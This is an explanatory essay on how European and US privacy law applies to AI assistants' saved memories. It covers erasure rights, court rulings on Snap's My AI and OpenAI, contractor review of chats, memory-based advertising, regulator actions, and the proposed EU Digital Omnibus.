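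The right to erasure applies when the user withdraws consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping the data, when the company no longer needs the data, or when it had no right to the data in the first place. Again, the company normally has up to a month. The regulation has no special rule for backups. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces a very similar law, accepts in its erasure guidance that data may stay in a backup until the company overwrites it, provided that the company puts the data "beyond use" in the meantime and tells people clearly what will happen. By that standard, a copy may stay on a backup disk for a while, but the assistant should not still be mentioning the illness after a month.

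### The same request to a trained model

The EDPB addressed AI models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. It rejected, as a general rule, some companies' argument that a model contains only numbers and no personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that somebody could extract personal data about the people in its training data, and very unlikely that the model would produce such data in reply to a query. Regulators have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

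If a model passes this test, Dana has no right to have it changed, because legally it holds nothing about her. The test favours her more than it may seem, since the company must be able to document the result. It would be weak evidence to show that the model no longer names her illness when asked, because the model may still contain that information.

The opinion also covers unlawfully trained models. Regulators can fine the company, order it to erase part of the training data or, where nothing milder would work, order it to erase the whole dataset or the model. But the EDPB left special categories of data, which include health data, out of its analysis, so the opinion doesn't address how the law protects a diagnosis that somebody typed in.

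Under the ICO's guidance on AI, a request to erase training data doesn't oblige a company to erase the models trained on it, unless a model contains the data or somebody could use the model to infer it. In that case the company may have to delete the model or retrain it without the data. The ICO first published this advice in 2020. Retraining is reasonable to ask of a company with a small model that predicts, say, late loan payments, but it isn't a realistic response to one user's request about a large language model. The ICO put its guidance under review after the UK changed its data protection law in June 2025, so the wording may change.

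### California's gap for inferences

California rarely requires consent before a company collects an adult's data. The company must give notice, and people can then ask to see, correct or delete the data it holds about them. It has 45 days to respond. Since January 2025, the law has also covered personal information in AI systems that can output it. This includes some trained models, but the law doesn't explain how a company should delete information from one.

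The right to delete covers only information that the business collected *from* the consumer. Dana supplied her diagnosis, so she can have it deleted. But the company's own software wrote "Dana prefers cool destinations," and the company could argue that she may see and correct this note but can't insist on its deletion. The better reading is that a summary of her words, at least a close paraphrase, is still information collected from her. Her claim is weaker for an inference, which is further from her words.

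People in California also generally can't sue over a refused deletion. The act allows private lawsuits only for certain data breaches and leaves enforcement of the rest to the state's attorney general and privacy agency. This helps explain why American lawsuits against AI companies rely on wiretap laws, which are poorly suited to disputes over AI memory.

### The Cologne judgment on volunteered secrets

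On 17 September 2026, the Regional Court of Cologne decided a case about My AI, a ChatGPT-based chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. Germany's federation of consumer organisations had sued Snap, the app's owner, over advertising. According to *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot* (Pfitzer, 2026), the app shows a single notice before first use, which users must confirm with "Okay." The notice says that My AI may use what they type to improve Snap's products and personalize the experience, including ads.

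Snap's main defence was that it had never wanted sensitive information. It argued that because it advised users not to share any, those who did were forcing the data on the company. *LG Köln zu KI-Chatbot* (2026), a post on the German data protection blog de lege data, explains that the court rejected this because neither the regulation nor the case law of the EU's Court of Justice makes the protection of sensitive data depend on whether the company was looking for it.

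The judges also examined the product's design. The chatbot greeted new users by inviting them to ask all sorts of questions, which the court took as encouragement to share personal information. The advice against doing so was on a page that most users would never read, and it was only a recommendation. Snapchat accepts users from the age of 13, and Föhlisch, in *LG Köln*, quotes the court's view that young people are less alert to these risks than adults.

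Snap lost on the health data because it had not claimed to have explicit consent. The court also rejected the weaker grounds. It held that pressing "Okay" was not consent, and that Snap could not rely on legitimate interest because it hadn't told users about that interest when it collected the data. The court also doubted that the balance of interests would have favoured Snap with such a young audience. Advertising options ticked in advance were not consent either, although Snap had presented them as a chance to object.

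The case concerns advertising, but its reasoning applies easily to memory. Under the ruling on ticked boxes, a memory setting that is on by default isn't consent. A help page that advises users not to enter sensitive information doesn't protect a provider whose assistant invites them to talk about anything.

If other courts follow the Cologne court, it will be very hard to defend an assistant that saves a European user's diagnosis without being asked. The exports that Dash and colleagues collected, many of them from Europeans, contained at least 67 entries with specially protected data that no user had asked to save. A user who types "remember that I have MS" seems to give explicit consent to storing that fact, but it is less clear that the consent covers using it to choose a holiday.

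De lege data raises a serious objection to the ruling. Job applicants mention disabilities in cover letters, and customers describe their health in emails to a help desk. Any box that accepts free text can receive sensitive data, and no company can prevent it. If every such box requires explicit consent in advance, most organizations are breaking the law every day. The court emphasized the chatbot's design, which suggests that the rule could be limited to services that invite people to confide. A help desk doesn't greet people that way, but a general assistant comes much closer to doing so. The Cologne court is a court of first instance, so a higher court could still disagree.

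### Contractors who can see a user's memories

A leak in September 2026 showed that memory also raises the question of who reads a conversation. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the replies. Part of their work is to make ChatGPT less flattering and less inclined to present itself as human. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

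According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, the reviewers can also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. It sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and roughly where they live. This is the only episode here in which strangers read an assistant's memory. The summary also makes removing names less protective. A reviewer learns little from one anonymous question about heat and fatigue, but might work out who the person is if the summary mentions a diagnosis, a profession and a town. Garimella's analysis of donated memories found the same risk in combinations of harmless entries.

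Constantin argues that European law already settles what OpenAI owed its users. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice held that a company must tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it. This duty depends on what the company knows, so it applies even if the recipient couldn't identify anyone. On this reading, OpenAI had to tell users that contractors would receive their data, even though the contractors see no usernames.

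It is less clear whether OpenAI told users that people read their chats. It didn't answer when asked where it had done so, then pointed to a help page after publication. European law lets a company name categories of recipients, such as "service providers," instead of each one. A regulator might accept that phrase as technically covering the contractors but still find that it gave users no real idea that people read their chats. Google is more open, with a notice in Gemini that human reviewers see some saved chats. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, for users who switch on the relevant setting.

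### Advertising drawn from memory

Christakis reports in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 for adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans. Personalized ads are on by default, and if memory is also on, the company uses past chats and stored memories to select them. An unwanted memory can then affect which ads Dana sees, and she may not connect an ad for cooling clothing with something she typed about her manager.

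On 1 October 2026, LfD Niedersachsen (2026), the data protection regulator of the German state of Lower Saxony, publicly warned about the privacy risks of personalized advertising in AI chatbots. The warning is not a decision against any company. It came two weeks after the Cologne judgment, which requires explicit consent for using sensitive chat data in advertising. *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen* (2026), a report on that judgment by the digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, describes the consumer federation's complaint that My AI deliberately draws personal details out of its users.

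Christakis, a law professor who compared the policies of five chatbots, calls memory an emerging boundary of its own because it feeds training, human review, advertising and the records that a court can demand. He proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health. Conversations in this mode would not be used for training or advertising, few staff could read them, and the assistant could build up a memory that stayed within the mode. This goes further than ChatGPT's project-only memory, which limits what the assistant recalls elsewhere but not what the company does with the text. Christakis notes that Sealed Mode would need some independent check, since otherwise users would again be relying on a label.

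### Wiretap claims against OpenAI and Google

California's wiretap law forbids reading a message in transit without the consent of everyone taking part, and allows damages of $5,000 for each violation. In *Couture v. OpenAI Global, LLC*, filed in federal court in San Diego on 13 May 2026, Amargo Couture alleges that OpenAI helped Meta and Google read messages this way. She had asked ChatGPT about her health and finances. The complaint describes tracking code on the ChatGPT website that made a visitor's browser send a separate message to Meta while the page was in use. If the visitor was logged into Facebook, the message included a cookie with their Facebook ID, which anyone can use to find their profile. Couture wants to represent everyone in the United States who has entered queries on the site.

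The case is about tracking in the browser rather than what ChatGPT kept, but OpenAI's defense still matters for memory. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user’s privacy suit* (2026) reports that the company sought dismissal because Couture had accepted its privacy policy when she created an account and typed her prompts. The policy tells users that their prompts go to vendors and service providers. An obvious reply is that Meta is more than a vendor if it uses the data to sell its own advertising.

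If accepting a privacy policy is enough to permit sharing with outsiders, American users will find it hard to argue that they never agreed to memory, which providers describe at length in their help pages. The Cologne court, however, held that a similar act, pressing "Okay" on a notice that mentioned advertising, wasn't consent.

*Thele v. Google* is more relevant to the default settings behind memory. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) summarizes the allegation that Google turned on Gemini's "Smart features" by default and used them to analyse the contents of Gmail, Chat and Meet without informed consent. The claims include wiretapping, unlawful access to stored messages and violation of California's constitutional right to privacy. When similar accusations spread online in November 2025, Google denied changing anyone's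 settings or training Gemini on the content of Gmail. Connected apps are one way that information reaches an assistant's memory without the user typing it, though the case is not about whether Gemini remembered anything.

Farley and Saladrigas also describe *Khan v. Figma*, in which a customer objects that the design company changed its terms and then opted customers in to AI training. OpenAI made a loosely comparable change in April 2025, when it extended a memory setting to cover users' past chats. Users had left the setting on when it covered a list of notes. Nobody appears to have sued over that change.

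Wiretap law fits some of these claims better than others. Courts disagree about AI tools that listen to phone calls. A California court let a case continue against a company whose software analyses calls to businesses, because the company was *capable* of using the recordings for its own purposes. An Illinois court dismissed a federal claim over similar software because the analysis was part of the company's ordinary service. Wiretap claims don't work well against an assistant that remembers what its own user typed, since the provider was the intended recipient of the message and didn't intercept it. They work better when an assistant reads email, because the people who wrote to Dana at her Gmail address never dealt with Gemini and couldn't have turned it off.

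### A court order that suspended deletion

For more than four months in 2025, OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because of a court order. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and feared that users who had obtained copies of articles would delete the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside all output log data that it would otherwise delete, until further notice.

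The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most use of OpenAI's programming interface. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or business customers whose contracts meant that OpenAI kept no data. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it in June. The obligation to save new data ended on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI resumed deleting chats within 30 days. The logs it had already saved remained available for the case, and it still had to preserve data from some accounts that the publishers identified.

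The dispute is about copyright evidence, not memory, but it shows that a court can override any deletion promise. The court's order covered the model's output, so it applied to a reply that mentioned Dana's illness, but it didn't clearly cover the separate list of saved memories. OpenAI's users weren't parties to the case, and most had no practical way to object. European law might not have protected them either, because its right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims.

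Companies may also have to disclose the data they preserve. Later in the same litigation, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026. Litigants in many kinds of lawsuit, such as a divorce, would want a memory summary as evidence because it condenses years of chats onto one page.

### Regulators in Italy and the United States

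Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. Constantin reports that €9 million of the fine was for using personal data without an adequate legal basis, and that the Garante also ordered six months of public information advertising on Italian television and radio. The decision concerned how OpenAI had trained and launched ChatGPT, before the product had a memory feature. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026.

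The Garante's fine against Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, is more relevant to memory because people use Replika for an ongoing relationship. In April 2025 the regulator fined Luka €5 million for failing to identify a legal basis for its use of personal data, providing a poor privacy notice and not checking users' ages. It assessed the service as it was in early 2023 and didn't examine how Replika's memory works. It opened a separate inquiry into how Luka handles data in training. It is unclear whether Luka has appealed.

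The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed them, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Memory isn't the stated subject, but the FTC can act against companies that deceive customers, and a delete button that doesn't delete could count as deception.

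The FTC has acted on deletion failures before. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over its voice assistant Alexa. The government alleged, among other things, that when parents asked Amazon to delete their children's voice recordings, it kept written transcripts of them, an example of the derived-copy problem in an older product. Amazon denied breaking the law, and because the case was settled, no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC had gone further in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app that kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. The company had to delete the pictures and the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos.

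Of these precedents, Everalbum offers the strongest remedy for training on user data, and Alexa is the closest parallel to assistant memory. Both cases depended on a public agency choosing to act, and neither gave users a right they could enforce themselves.

### When a deleted memory comes back

None of these disputes began with a user whose deleted memory returned, although the audit by Jarin and colleagues found that this happens. Such a complaint is hard to prove. If a user reports on a forum that ChatGPT mentioned something they had deleted, the source could also be a forgotten chat, a connected email account or a lucky guess, and only the company could find out which.

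In Europe, Dana could build a much stronger complaint with the right of access:

1. She requests a copy of her data and keeps it, so that she has a record of what the company held.
2. She deletes the diagnosis everywhere she can find it, asks the company in writing to erase it, and notes the date.
3. She waits a month, which covers both the legal deadline and the 30 days that OpenAI allows itself.
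4. She asks about her health in a temporary chat with personalization on, and takes a screenshot of the answer.
5. She requests a second copy of her data and compares it with the first.
6. If the diagnosis is still there, or the assistant still brings it up, she complains to her national regulator, which is free.

Comparing the two copies matters most because it doesn't rely on the assistant's account of itself. If a copy lacks the diagnosis but the assistant still repeats it, that suggests the company left something out of the copy, which is itself a breach. She should send the request in step 2 by email or form, not in the chat.

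### What the EU may change

These rights may soon be weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their position on its data protection part, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification. This part is not yet law, because the European Parliament still has to settle its own position, probably in February 2027 according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and the institutions then have to negotiate.

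A new Article 88 bis would allow companies to use personal data to develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent. Companies often claim this ground already, but lawyers dispute it. Because the article covers operation as well as development, it could plausibly apply to memory. Companies would then have a much firmer legal basis for remembering ordinary details by default, and users would be left with an opt-out, the right to object.

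Observers disagree about how much the AI article would change. KIberblick reads it as still requiring companies to weigh their interests against the user's, because that test is part of legitimate interest. In *AI*, published by the European privacy group noyb, the group's founder Max Schrems calls the change "digital expropriation" and argues that the company's interest would typically win. The piece adds that the safeguards in the text only repeat duties that companies already have. Both readings could be right if the test stays in the law but regulators seldom find against a company. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the position to cause argument. Germany backed the AI article, according to noyb, but KIberblick lists it with Austria and Estonia among the countries that voted against the whole package. Germany's main complaint was that the text protects trade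 secrets too weakly.

Sensitive data would have a narrower exception. It would cover only sensitive data that was in the training data incidentally, and a company that found such data would have to delete it. If that was technically impossible, the company would have to stop the information from appearing in the model's output or reaching others. For Dana, suppression would then be legally sufficient. The exception doesn't seem to cover an assistant that deliberately saves her diagnosis as a memory, so the Cologne court's demand for explicit consent would still apply.

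Two other changes would affect memory. Companies could more easily refuse access requests that they consider unfounded or excessive. Dash and colleagues used the right of access to learn what ChatGPT saves. Step 5 of Dana's complaint also depends on that right, and a company might call a second request within weeks excessive. The position would also treat data without names as no longer personal for an outside recipient who can't identify anyone. Contractors who review chats for a company would still be covered, because this change doesn't apply to anyone processing data on another's instructions. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states refused a broader change to the definition of personal data, which the EU's data protection authorities had opposed. Under that definition, a company could have argued that a memory summary without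 a name was not personal data at all.
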